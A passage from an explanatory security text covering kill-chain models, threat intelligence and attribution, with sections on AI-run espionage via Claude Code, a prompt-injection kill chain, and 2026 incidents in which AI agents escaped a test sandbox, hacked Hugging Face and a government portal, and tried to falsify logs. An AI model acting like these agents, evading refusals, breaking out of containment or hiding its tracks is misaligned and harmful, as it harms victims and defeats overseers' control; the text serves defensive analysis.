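| Subject | Technical committees | Missile defence conference | Celebrities without make-up |
| Sender | Address A | Address A | Address B |
| Network address of the sender | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Flaw | Known, in Adobe Acrobat | Same | Unknown, in PowerPoint |
| Encryption of the hidden files | Simple method, key 1 | Same method, key 1 | Same method, key 2 |
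| Backdoor | Version X | Version X | Version X |

Neither Microsoft nor the defenders knew of the PowerPoint flaw when the 23 March email arrived. Microsoft acknowledged it ten days later and released a fix on 12 May, so for 50 days no update could protect a computer from it. Lockheed Martin still stopped the email, because the intruder had sent it from the same network address and with the same backdoor as the 4 March email.

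That network address had first appeared in an email the company had already blocked. Many security teams would have just deleted the email, but the analysts examined it as if the attack had succeeded, so they had the address on file 19 days later. Hutchins and colleagues recommend doing this with every failed attack, because a message that a filter blocks for one reason may contain a new exploit or backdoor that the next message will deliver differently.

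The case shows that an intruder who exploits an unknown flaw can still fail by reusing something else, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The method's developers chose the example, and they do not report how many intrusions the method missed. They could not have counted them all, because an intruder who changed everything might never have appeared in their records. They also do not compare the method with a simpler defence. An ordinary list of blocked addresses would also have stopped the email of 23 March if somebody had added the right address.

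### The intruder with a valid login

Lockheed Martin found an intruder in May or early June 2011. Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013) reports that the intruder was using a business partner's login, including the partner's SecurID token, a device that produces a new code for each login. The intruder therefore did not need a malicious file. "We almost missed it," said Steve Adegbite, the company's director of cybersecurity. The staff thought at first that the intruder was a new member of the department.

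The intruder then set off alarms by trying to collect, in stages, data unrelated to the partner's work. Lockheed Martin also had a system that refused data even to properly logged-in users if they had no valid reason to see it, which fills the gap in the last row of the table. According to Adegbite, the company lost no information. Intruders had broken into RSA, which makes the tokens, a few months earlier, but Lockheed Martin never confirmed a connection.

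This is again the company's own account. The alarms looked for unusual use, as James Anderson had proposed in 1980, and the refusals were need-to-know enforced by software. The kill chain helped mainly by making the staff look for ways to stop an intruder who was already inside, though the headline gives it most of the credit. With a valid login, the intruder could skip most of the early phases and the safeguards against them. Adegbite warned that the approach, which had cost Lockheed Martin millions of dollars, made sense only for organisations that attract this kind of attacker.

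### Is one safeguard enough?

Hutchins and colleagues write that "just one mitigation" breaks the chain, and conclude that intruders have no inherent advantage. This contradicted a common saying in security that the attacker has to be lucky only once while the defender has to be right every time. Howard's *Kill chain models* (2022) supports them with an example in which intruders need 100 steps and the defender has a safeguard against each one. If the intruders find a new exploit for step 37, the other 99 safeguards can still stop them.

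The claim is true of a safeguard that works. Real safeguards work some of the time, and nobody knows beforehand which one will work against the next attack. If an attack has n stages, and the defence at each stage stops a share s of attacks independently of the others, then:

chance that an attack gets through = (1 − s)ⁿ

If each of seven stages stops 30 per cent of the attacks that reach it, 0.7⁷, or about 8 per cent, get through, compared with 70 per cent for a single stage. If the intruder can skip four of the stages, the figure rises to 0.7³, or about 34 per cent. To bring it back to 8 per cent, the defender would have to stop about 56 per cent of attacks at each of the remaining three stages. These figures assume that the safeguards fail independently, which is optimistic.

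A persistent intruder also tries more than once. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 58 per cent against seven such stages and over 98 per cent against three. Learning between attempts therefore matters more than the number of stages. If the defenders study the first failed attack and raise the chance of stopping the intruder at each of the seven stages from 30 to 50 per cent, the next attempt has less than a 1 per cent chance of succeeding.

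Hutchins and colleagues evidently did not want to rely on one safeguard, since they suggest recording, for every attempt, which phases had a working block, which had only an alarm and which had nothing. An ordinary report counts an attack as "blocked" whether one safeguard could have stopped it or five could. Defenders can use the fuller record to find the more worrying attacks, which only one safeguard could have stopped.

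### What the chain leaves out

The model fits the attacks its developers saw most, in which a stranger sends a malicious file. Five of its seven phases, from weaponisation to command and control, are about making malicious software, getting it into the network and keeping it running. The model treats the edge of the company's network as the line to defend and puts almost everything an intruder does after getting in into the last phase. An employee who steals files needs only that phase. The paper acknowledges this to some extent by presenting the model as one for computer espionage and citing other researchers' work on insiders.

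Howard complains that the paper offers a strategy but little practical instruction. It leaves readers to work out how to collect information about intruders, analyse it and turn it into safeguards. Three later schemes provide different parts of that instruction.

David Bianco's Pyramid of Pain (2013) ranks indicators by how much trouble an intruder has when defenders can detect them. *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1* (2015), published by Bianco's then employer, Sqrrl, explains the levels. File hashes are at the bottom, because changing a single character in a file changes its hash. Network addresses come next, then domain names, which an intruder at least has to register and pay for. The traces that an intruder's software leaves on networks and computers are above these, followed by the software itself. The intruder's habits, such as sending engineers a PDF with a backdoor in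 it, are at the top. They are the hardest to change and to detect, and Sqrrl sold software for detecting them.

By this ranking, the March 2009 case rested on weak evidence, because the network address and the identical backdoor were both easy to change. An intruder who had spent another hour or two on the email of 23 March might have got it through. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has since developed a method for writing alarms that are harder to avoid. Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke (2024) present it in *Summiting the Pyramid* as a way to apply Bianco's idea.

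ATT&CK, from the same non-profit, is a public catalogue of what intruders do. Howard dates its first version to 2013, while Muller (2024), in *Cybersecurity in practice*, dates its release to 2015. The catalogue separates an intruder's aim (a tactic, such as getting data out), the general method (a technique, such as sending it through a web service) and the exact way a particular group does it (a procedure). Using a stolen but valid login counts as a technique, so the catalogue can describe the intruder of 2011. ATT&CK also gave security companies a shared vocabulary. Before that, each company used its own terms, and someone had to translate a report by hand before another company could use it. In 2022 the catalogue covered about 150 groups, nearly all of them working for governments, and Howard estimated that it left out about 100 others, including criminals.

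In 2017 Paul Pols combined the existing versions into the Unified Kill Chain. Its 18 phases cover getting in, moving through the network and reaching the goal, and an intruder may skip or repeat any of them. This is more accurate than the earlier versions, but with so many optional phases it is closer to a checklist than a chain. Muller considers all these schemes variations on a single way of thinking, which shapes what analysts regard as a threat.

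### An AI model does most of the work

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that intruders were using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group working for the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

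Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases: choosing targets, reconnaissance, finding and testing flaws, stealing passwords and moving between machines, collecting data, and writing up the results. People chose the targets, and Claude then did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, sometimes making several requests a second. The operators mainly gave permission at certain points, such as before Claude attacked a system, used stolen passwords to reach other systems, or copied data out.

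In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing and using an exploit, and exploring the network behind it. The human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. The intruders had shortened their kill chain, as the Air Force wanted to do with its own in 2003. In the wholesaler's exercise described earlier, an analyst took more than four and a half hours to open an alert, by which time an attack at this speed would be over.

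Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the operators told it that they worked for legitimate security companies carrying out tests, and their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless one at a time. Honest security testers also scan networks, test passwords and summarise databases. Anthropic noticed the campaign only because the activity went on for so long. A check that examines each request separately is weak against this method because the evidence of an attack is in the sequence of requests.

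Claude also made the intruders' work harder by reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so they had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but models have improved greatly since then, and it would be unwise to rely on such errors now.

The account comes from Anthropic, whose product the intruders used and which could see only what passed through Claude. The report names no victims and lists no network addresses or file hashes, so other defenders cannot use it to search their own records. Anthropic did inform the authorities and share information with some of those affected. Hashes of the intruders' tools might not have helped much, because nearly all the tools were ordinary open-source programs that legitimate testers also use.

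### Which stage gets cheaper

Before a model is released, evaluators try to estimate how much it would help an attacker. Many tests measure one skill, such as exploiting a software flaw, and produce a score that does not help a defender decide what to do. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) used the kill chain to organise such tests. They examined more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven common types of attack, such as phishing, malicious software and the use of unknown flaws. For each type, they looked for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, money or skill from an attacker.

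Rodriguez and colleagues argue that AI is most dangerous where it makes a bottleneck in an attack easy to get past. If finding an unknown flaw takes an expert months, few attackers can do it, and that difficulty gives defenders some protection. They lose it when a model can do the work in an afternoon. The paper proposes something like an inflation index, in which evaluators would re-estimate the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks with each new model.

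In a test of this approach, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 unpublished challenges. It succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts at tasks such as avoiding detection, but in only 6 per cent of attempts at exploiting flaws. Those scores are now out of date. The more lasting finding is that evaluators had concentrated on exploitation and paid too little attention to reconnaissance, evasion and staying inside a network, where AI could help attackers just as much.

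Lockheed Martin's method also depends on costs, because Hutchins and colleagues assume that intruders must reuse tools and servers when making new ones for every attack would be too expensive. In March 2009 the intruder had a valuable new exploit but kept the old backdoor. An AI model that programs well can rewrite the backdoor for every email at almost no cost, so a list of known files is even less useful than Bianco's ranking suggests. Servers and accounts are harder to replace because somebody has to obtain them, and an intruder who wants a company's data still has to get it out. Defenders should therefore put more effort into the stages where intruders use servers and accounts or take data out.

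### A kill chain for prompt injection

So far the AI has been on the attacker's side, but an attacker can also use prompt injection to turn a victim's own AI agent against them. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues describe such attacks in seven stages in *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026). They call the injected text "promptware" because they think it now behaves more like malicious software than like a trick question. They also classified 36 published attacks and demonstrations from February 2023 to January 2026, and the counts below come from their list.

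| Stage | What happens | Attacks, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The model reads the attacker's text | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model to do something it should refuse | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The text makes the model find out what it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The text stays in a memory, mailbox or document and works again later | 17 |
| Command and control | The model keeps fetching new orders from the attacker | 2 |
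| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, programs or people | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The model leaks data, spends money or runs code, for example | 36 |

Reconnaissance comes after the attacker gets in, because the injected text can prompt the model to list its files and tools. Attackers rarely need to do this, since they usually know which product they are attacking. Command and control is rare too. In one demonstration, a web page made ChatGPT store an instruction in its memory to keep checking a GitHub page for new instructions. In another, a worm called Morris II made email assistants copy the attacker's text into the messages they sent, which spread it to the recipients' assistants.

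Some of the terms don't fit well. In an ordinary break-in, privilege escalation means gaining permissions that the intruder did not have. Here the model's permissions stay the same, and the attacker changes only what the model will do with them. An attacker who uses an injected email to make an assistant forward a document may not need this stage, because the assistant already forwards documents every day. Brodt and colleagues accept that attackers skip and combine stages, and offer the chain as an aid to thinking.

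They also argue that attacks are getting longer. None of the 3 attacks from 2023 covered four or more stages, but 7 of the 12 from 2024 did, as did 15 of the 21 since then. No attack covered more than five. The trend is plausible because agents have gained memories and more tools, which make the extra stages possible. But the 36 attacks are prominent cases they selected, and most are demonstrations by researchers, who get more attention for a new and elaborate attack than for another simple one. The figures are therefore weak evidence of what criminals usually do.

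The strongest argument for the kill chain is that it draws attention to what happens after the injection. *SoK* (2026), a survey that classifies injected texts by technique, excludes persistence, command and control, and lateral movement. That is reasonable for a survey of wording, but a company that thinks only about wording will buy a better filter and forget to check what its agent has stored in memory. Brodt and colleagues list safeguards for the later stages, such as asking a person before the agent writes to its long-term memory, detecting outgoing messages that repeat incoming ones, and planting false records that raise an alarm when read.

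### The agent already has the access

Lockheed Martin's chain becomes much shorter when the target is an agent like the wholesaler's, which can already read mail and open files.

| Phase | Breaking into an office computer | Injecting a prompt into an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Study the staff and their software | Shrinks to finding an address whose mail the agent reads |
| Weaponisation | Build a file that exploits a flaw | Shrinks to writing a paragraph |
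| Delivery | Get the file past the filters | Remains, since the agent must read the text |
| Exploitation | Run code on the computer | Remains, since the model must follow the text |
| Installation | Add a backdoor | Vanishes unless the attacker wants to come back |
| Command and control | Open a channel for orders | Usually vanishes, since the text contains the orders |
| Actions on objectives | Find and copy the files | Remains, but the agent does the work |

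Three full stages are left, so an attack that would have got past seven weak safeguards 8 per cent of the time now gets past three 34 per cent of the time. Antivirus programs and software updates also do little there, because the agent runs no malicious code and the company's own program sends the files.

The chain is even shorter when agents do harm with no attacker involved, like those that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Nobody has to deliver or inject anything, so the owner can stop the agents only while they are acting.

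### Checks for a shorter chain

A shorter chain needs stronger checks. Seven independent checks will let through only one attack in a hundred if each stops about 48 per cent of the attacks that reach it, but with three checks, each must stop about 78 per cent. Filters that look for suspicious wording are unlikely to stop that many, so fixed limits on what the agent can reach and where it can send data matter more.

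For the wholesaler, this means checking the agent when it reads an email, when it decides to use a tool and when it sends anything out. Trust labels can supply the first check, permissions for a single task the second, and lists of permitted readers the third. The first failed check should pause the agent.

The company also needs to record these steps together under one task number, including any requests that the software refused. "Read email 14", "requested the salary file" and "tried to write to a new address" look like a theft when they are listed together, but each may look innocent in a separate log, as the small tasks did to Claude.

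When a check stops an attack, the company should investigate the email as Lockheed Martin investigated the one of 4 March 2009. It can search other mailboxes for messages from the same sender, look for anything the email left in the agent's memory, and feed the email to an isolated copy of the agent with the check switched off to see what the attacker wanted next. The exact wording is hardly worth keeping, because the attacker can easily change it. The address that was supposed to receive the salary file and the order in which the agent attempted its actions are more useful. If the isolated copy looks for the payroll password after the salary file, the company knows which password to change and which request should set off the next alarm.

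## Threat intelligence, attribution and the sharing of incidents

When the wholesaler runs a hostile email through an isolated copy of its agent and learns which password to change, it produces a small piece of threat intelligence. Armed forces and secret services organise such work as a loop, the intelligence cycle, which American military textbooks were teaching by the late 1940s:

1. **Set questions:** somebody with a decision to make, such as a commander, says what they need to know.
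2. **Collect:** spies, listening posts or computer logs supply material that might contain the answer.
3. **Analyse:** specialists work out what the material means and how far to trust it.
4. **Deliver:** the specialists give the answer to the person who asked, in time and in a usable form.
5. **Revise:** the decision and the enemy's reaction raise new questions.

In practice, the steps of the intelligence cycle overlap, and collectors tend to gather whatever they can reach. The useful part of the cycle is that it begins and ends with somebody's decision.

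### An astronomer sets a trap

In August 1986 an accounting program at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California could not balance the books because somebody had added an account without a billing address. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (1988), by Clifford Stoll, an astronomer on the staff, describes how the laboratory watched the intruder for most of a year instead of shutting off access.

The staff attached printers to the incoming lines and recorded every keystroke. The intruder had a system manager's powers and switched off audit logs wherever possible, but could not see or alter the printouts. This followed James Anderson's advice to keep the log on separate equipment. The intruder tried to enter about 450 computers, mostly looking for military ones, and got into more than 30. The intruder used ordinary methods, and on about one machine in twenty, a standard account name and password was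 enough.

The connections led back through a defence contractor in Virginia and a university in Bremen to another German city. They seldom lasted more than a few minutes, so telephone technicians couldn't find the exact line. The staff therefore wrote fake memos about the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US missile defence programme, and put an alarm on the files. The intruder read them for more than an hour, which gave the technicians time to complete the trace. The memos also invited readers to write to a fictitious secretary for more documents. A few months later, someone in the United States wrote to the secretary asking for classified information. A German court convicted the lead hacker, Markus Hess, of espionage in 1990. According to the consultancy BRG, the group had been stealing secrets for the KGB.

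Decoy files are still in use. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Document-Seeding Tactics Echo Decades-Old Hacker-Hunting Trick* explains that they expose intruders because no legitimate user has a reason to open them. That assumption is less reliable for AI agents. An agent investigating why sales fell may open every file it can access, including decoys, without malicious intent. A decoy is a much better alarm for an agent whose task requires only 12 emails.

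Watching an intruder is also dangerous. Before the laboratory noticed anything, the intruder had entered a computer that was controlling a medical experiment, and could have injured a patient. Stoll's team could cut the connection or add noise to the line when the intruder reached something sensitive. An agent works too fast for anyone to do that by hand, so it is safer to watch one in an isolated copy.

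### Response teams and security firms

The intruder tried hundreds of sites, but only five contacted the laboratory about it. When Stoll asked government agencies for help, they often answered that the problem was interesting but was somebody else's responsibility. In May 1988 he called for a central clearinghouse that would receive reports, judge their importance and send out solutions people could trust.

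Six months later, on 2 November 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself through thousands of computers on the internet. Some administrators disconnected their machines from the network and so missed the emails explaining how to stop it. Before the end of that month, DARPA had set up the first computer emergency response team, CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University. Other countries and companies set up their own teams, and in 1990 the teams formed an international forum called FIRST.

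Commercial firms took over the rest of the cycle, and many of them hired former intelligence officers. Muller, who observed security organisations in Norway, the United States and Britain between 2018 and 2020, describes how they had treated security as repairing technical flaws that unknown people might exploit, but came to see their job as studying particular attackers and their aims, and looking for them. The same firms often sell both descriptions of threats and protection against them, whereas analysts in a secret service do not usually sell products to the people whose questions they answer.

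### Words for odds

In 1951 American intelligence officials warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to lead the office responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When Kent asked colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20 per cent to 80. Kent therefore proposed fixed meanings, which appeared in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964):

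| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Attribution, or working out who was behind an attack, usually takes several steps, so it helps to put a number on the uncertainty of each. Suppose it is probable, which means about 75 per cent on Kent's scale, that a certain group broke into a company, and also probable that, if so, a government ordered it. The chance that both are true is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 per cent, which the scale classes as about even. A headline that names the government leaves out this uncertainty.

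### Comparing explanations

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, thought analysts went wrong mainly by settling on one explanation and collecting support for it. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), he recommended listing all the plausible explanations, testing every piece of evidence against each, and preferring the explanation with the least evidence against it. This method could have helped Stoll's team, who had clues to a foreign intruder early on but found each one baffling because they assumed they were chasing a Berkeley student.

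| Evidence | Local student | Hobbyist abroad | Spy abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used well-known flaws | fits | fits | fits |
| Searched for "nuclear" and "sdi" | fits | fits | fits |
| Used AT&T's Unix commands, not Berkeley's | against | fits | fits |
| Chose some German passwords | against | fits | fits |
| Network delays suggested an overseas connection | against | fits | fits |
| A stranger wrote to the invented secretary | against | against | fits |

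The search for "nuclear" was the most alarming clue but one of the least useful, because a curious student might also have typed it. The letter was the only clue that pointed to a spy rather than a hobbyist.

Heuer's method makes an analyst's reasoning easy for a colleague to check, but it may not make the answer more accurate. In 2018 Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami gave intelligence analysts a problem in judging probabilities. Those trained in the method did slightly worse than those who weren't. Combining several analysts' estimates improved accuracy considerably.

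### The Diamond Model

In 2013 Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz proposed a way to organise the facts of an intrusion. Every event has an adversary, a capability (such as a malicious program), infrastructure (such as the server that delivers it) and a victim. Analysts draw these as the corners of a diamond and use what they know about one corner to discover another.

Stoll's team did this with the Virginia contractor's telephone bills. The intruder was using the contractor's modems as infrastructure, and the bills listed hundreds of short calls to other computers. From them the team learned of more victims and that the attacks had begun months earlier. The indicators described in the previous section mostly belong to the capability and infrastructure corners. The adversary's corner is the hardest to fill, and a defender who only wants to block a server can leave it empty.

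### Colours instead of clearances

A company that has suffered a break-in may want to warn others without reading about it in the newspaper. In the early 2000s a British government centre devised the Traffic Light Protocol for this, and FIRST now maintains it. The sender marks each message with a colour:

- **Red** is only for the people who receive it.
- **Amber** may go to those who need to know in the recipient's organisation and among its clients. "Amber+strict" leaves out the clients.
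- **Green** may circulate in the security community but not in public.
- **Clear** may go to anyone.

The Traffic Light Protocol is a much simpler form of classification. Its colours show who may see a message rather than how much harm its disclosure would do, and nobody investigates the recipients or threatens them with prison. The protocol works because people who leak stop receiving warnings. An AI agent has no reputation to protect, and may paste an amber warning into a reply to a customer. The company using the agent would have to turn the colour into a list of permitted readers that its software enforces, as FIDES does with email.

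### What outsiders can piece together

Operations security is the study of what an opponent can learn from individually harmless details. The name comes from the Vietnam War. In 1966 and 1967 an American team, code-named Purple Dragon, investigated why the enemy so often seemed to expect bombing raids. One reason was that flight plans went to civilian air traffic controllers before the bombers took off. In the method that grew out of this work, an organization identifies the facts an opponent would most like to know, then checks whether its own activity reveals signs of them to an outsider.

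Stoll's intruder found little that was not already public. The exceptions included unclassified summaries of US Army plans for nuclear, biological and chemical warfare in central Europe. The intruder also searched the laboratory's email for signs of discovery, so Stoll's team discussed the investigation by telephone and planted a few reassuring messages for the intruder to find.

Anyone investigating an AI agent should also keep their messages about the investigation where the agent can't read them. An agent that manages the office mail can read about its own investigation there, as the model in Anthropic's blackmail experiment read about its own planned shutdown.

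### How good is the intelligence?

In 2020, Bouwman and colleagues made the first independent comparison of expensive commercial feeds. They found almost no overlap between the indicators from two leading sellers, or between those indicators and four large free lists. Even for 22 groups of attackers that both sellers said they tracked, the overlap averaged between 2.5 and 4 per cent. When an indicator appeared in both feeds, the slower seller listed it about a month after the other.

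A small overlap suggests that both sellers miss most malicious addresses. Suppose each lists 1,000 addresses and 30 are on both lists. The first seller has then found 3 per cent of the second's addresses. If the lists are independent samples, it has presumably found about 3 per cent of all malicious addresses, which would put the total at around 33,000. The sellers probably look in different places, so this estimate is too high, but a buyer of either feed should not assume that an unlisted address is safe.

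Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 professionals who used paid intelligence, and poor coverage did not worry them much. Their analysts were short of time, so they valued reports that saved it. That is a sensible reason to buy a feed, though it isn't the one vendors advertise.

Sharing information free of charge has its own problems. In 2022 Bouwman and another group of colleagues studied a coalition of more than 4,000 volunteers fighting pandemic-related attacks. Its list of malicious web domains mostly repeated what existing sources already had, because an automatic quality check removed many of the volunteers' own discoveries. Only a few per cent of the listed domains concerned the pandemic, but about three quarters of those were new to the established systems.

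Published reports have a different bias. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay examined a decade of them in *A Tale of Two Cybers* (2021) and found that only about 13 per cent of security companies' reports discussed an attack on civil society, such as activists or charities. Companies study threats to customers who can pay and publish the cases that advertise their skill. Deibert directs the Citizen Lab, a university group that investigates attacks on activists, so the authors had a stake in the question, but the incentive they describe is clear. The number of published reports about a group is therefore a poor measure of how often attackers target it, because it mostly reflects who buys security.

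### AI companies report on themselves

AI developers now publish threat intelligence too. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft described how five government-linked groups had used OpenAI's models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have issued regular reports on misuse since then. These reports cover behaviour that no outsider could see, but each company sees only its own service and chooses which cases to publish. Nobody can write such a report about a model that attackers run on their own machines.

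Public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, depend heavily on news stories. They are useful for finding examples of a failure but are a poor guide to how common it is.

Laws have begun to require AI developers to report incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and its voluntary code of practice suggests a five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach. A California law that took effect in January 2026 allows 15 days for most incidents, but it counts loss of control over a model as an incident only if it causes death or injury.

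An Australian case shows how long it can take to discover and report an incident. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got around a refusal from a government statistics portal. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that the agent read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the agency on 10 September, through a public mailbox for reporting software flaws. The agency told Australia's signals intelligence service five days later. Personal medical records were apparently not involved.

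Of the 84 days before the warning, the break-in went unnoticed for 54, and OpenAI knew about it for the other 30. A five-day reporting deadline would have shortened only those 30 days. Finding the break-in sooner would have required better monitoring by OpenAI or the portal's owners, and Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health Data Files* says that the authorities are investigating why their own systems missed it. A duty to tell a regulator in Brussels or Sacramento would not have helped Australia unless somebody passed the report on. Companies and governments need to exchange the name of a person on duty before an incident, because a message sent to a public mailbox may wait to be read.

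### Who did it, when an agent did it?

When Hugging Face announced the break-in of 11 to 13 July 2026, it knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but not whose system it was. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent goes rogue in unprecedented hack*, OpenAI then discovered that its own models had done it. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face on 20 July.

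Three of the Diamond Model's four corners are easy to fill in. The victim was Hugging Face, the infrastructure began with OpenAI's test machines, and the capability included an unknown software flaw and some exposed passwords. The fourth corner, the adversary, is unusual here. The model distinguishes the operator, who carries out an attack, from the customer, who benefits from it. In this attack the agents were the operators, and there was no customer. The agents were looking for the answers to a test of hacking skill that OpenAI had set them.

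An investigator at the wholesaler who finds that the salary file has gone to an outside address has at least four explanations to compare.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy used a stolen token | Calls from an unfamiliar machine, missing from the agent's own log | Cancel the token and find the leak |
| An attacker hijacked the agent | The address first appears in text the agent read | Check outside text more strictly |
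| Somebody gave a bad instruction | The manager's request could mean "send the file" | Rewrite the request and narrow the access |
| The model did it unprompted | The agent does it again with all outside text removed | Withdraw the model and tell its developer |

The last row describes an advantage over ordinary counter-intelligence, which is that the company can repeat the events with one thing changed. Investigators could not rerun Aldrich Ames's career without his debts, but the company can run the agent's task 20 times with a suspicious email and 20 times without it. If the agent sends the file out in 12 of the runs with the email and none of the runs without it, the email almost certainly played a part. To do this, the company must have recorded the exact inputs, the model's version and the agent's permissions in a log the agent could not alter. The agents at Hugging Face tried to falsify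 logs. A capable model may also recognise a rerun as a test and behave better.

Several explanations of an incident can be true at once. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, and had left the test machines a limited connection for installing software. The models found a way out through that connection and used it. OpenAI had to correct both the human mistake in the setup and the models' behavior in breaking in. Showing that the models carried out the break-in should not settle who is legally responsible for it.

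### A hotline for accidents

Attribution matters most between governments, because a victim that mistakes an accident for an attack may retaliate. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares it to the nuclear hotline. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through it.

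In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says that an agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely trigger for using the channel. But each government would first have to make its own companies report such events, and then the two would have to agree on a threshold. The Australian case suggests how much work this would take, since nobody at OpenAI knew about the accident for 54 days. If the agent had entered a Chinese ministry's portal instead, Washington could not have explained the accident for at least that long.

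A hotline message is also intelligence from an interested party, since a government that ordered an attack can call it an accident. The other side will want evidence, such as the agent's logs and instructions, but those records may reveal what the model can do, which the two competitors want to hide from each other. Triolo expects that whether the channel survives tense periods will depend on how it protects such information. Even an early warning with few details would be useful, because the victim could start shutting the agent out before anyone settled who was to blame.

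### More warnings than repairs

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use its Mythos Preview model to look for flaws in important software. The company also searches open-source programs itself, reports the flaws it finds to their maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, and keeps a public count (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Findings |
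|---|---|
| Models suggested a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it as real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers replied | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a repair | 629 |

The reports include 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly, without the firms' review. About one report in eight had led to a repair.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 repairs, with 15 added since September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that VulnCheck counted entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while the figure of 629 covers every reported flaw that has a repair. The larger figure is the better measure of safety. According to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), it was 421 in September,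 so maintainers released about 208 more repairs in two months, not 15. Over the same period, the number of reports in the ledger more than doubled. Some of the newest reports will lead to repairs later, but for now the backlog is growing.

The firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed, so the models do find real flaws. But the firms reviewed only a sixth of the findings, and the confirmed flaws include duplicates and some that maintainers see no reason to fix. The models are less helpful in showing maintainers which reports to read first. Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way. Like Kent's "serious possibility", such ratings are too imprecise to help a maintainer set priorities.

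Maintainers have had mixed experiences with Anthropic's vulnerability reports. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, whose software encrypts much of the web's traffic, told Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) that the reports were as good as people's and sometimes better, especially when they came with a working exploit that an engineer could check at once. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the 34 published, 19 described no vulnerability, six described minor ones and nine still awaited a verdict. If each took two hours, 45 reports would take a maintainer more than two working weeks.

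Delay wastes some of the effort. By September, maintainers had repaired 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them. By November, Anthropic had marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates of its own.

In 1988 Stoll asked how to tell honest people about a flaw without also telling criminals, and wondered whether mathematics could help. Hashes offer a partial answer. Anthropic's ledger includes a hash of each finding's full description, as *About this dashboard* (2026) explains. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text has not changed. Anthropic can therefore prove what it knew without helping attackers, but the hash doesn't help the maintainer, who still has to write the fix.

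Anthropic says the bottleneck is people's capacity to check, report and repair. Its newer scanning service, which started in October, has the maintainers who sign up do the checking, but it also lets them specify which parts of a program to test, which inputs to distrust and how to rate severity. In intelligence-cycle terms, the people who must act on the reports now help set the questions. They can also pause the reports, which may be the most useful setting for a volunteer who already has 45 waiting.

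## What the language of war does to security work

A volunteer with 45 flaw reports to check is doing some of the most useful work in security, but the field's military vocabulary hardly covers it. Security staff say they "hunt" intruders and "kill" attacks, but that they just "install" updates. The difference may be only one of style, but if the words affect who gets promoted, what a company buys or how an investigator explains an accident, a company that talks about its AI agents as enemies may also manage them badly.

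### Learning the doctrine

In *The Library of Sparta* (2014), Raymond, Conti and Cross argued that the trouble with military language in security was that people didn't understand it. They said people misused terms such as "kill chain" and put off customers who knew what the terms meant. Companies sold lists of bad addresses as "threat intelligence", though collecting information is only one part of producing intelligence. They recommended reading military doctrine, the written principles that guide armed forces, much of which the US publishes for free.

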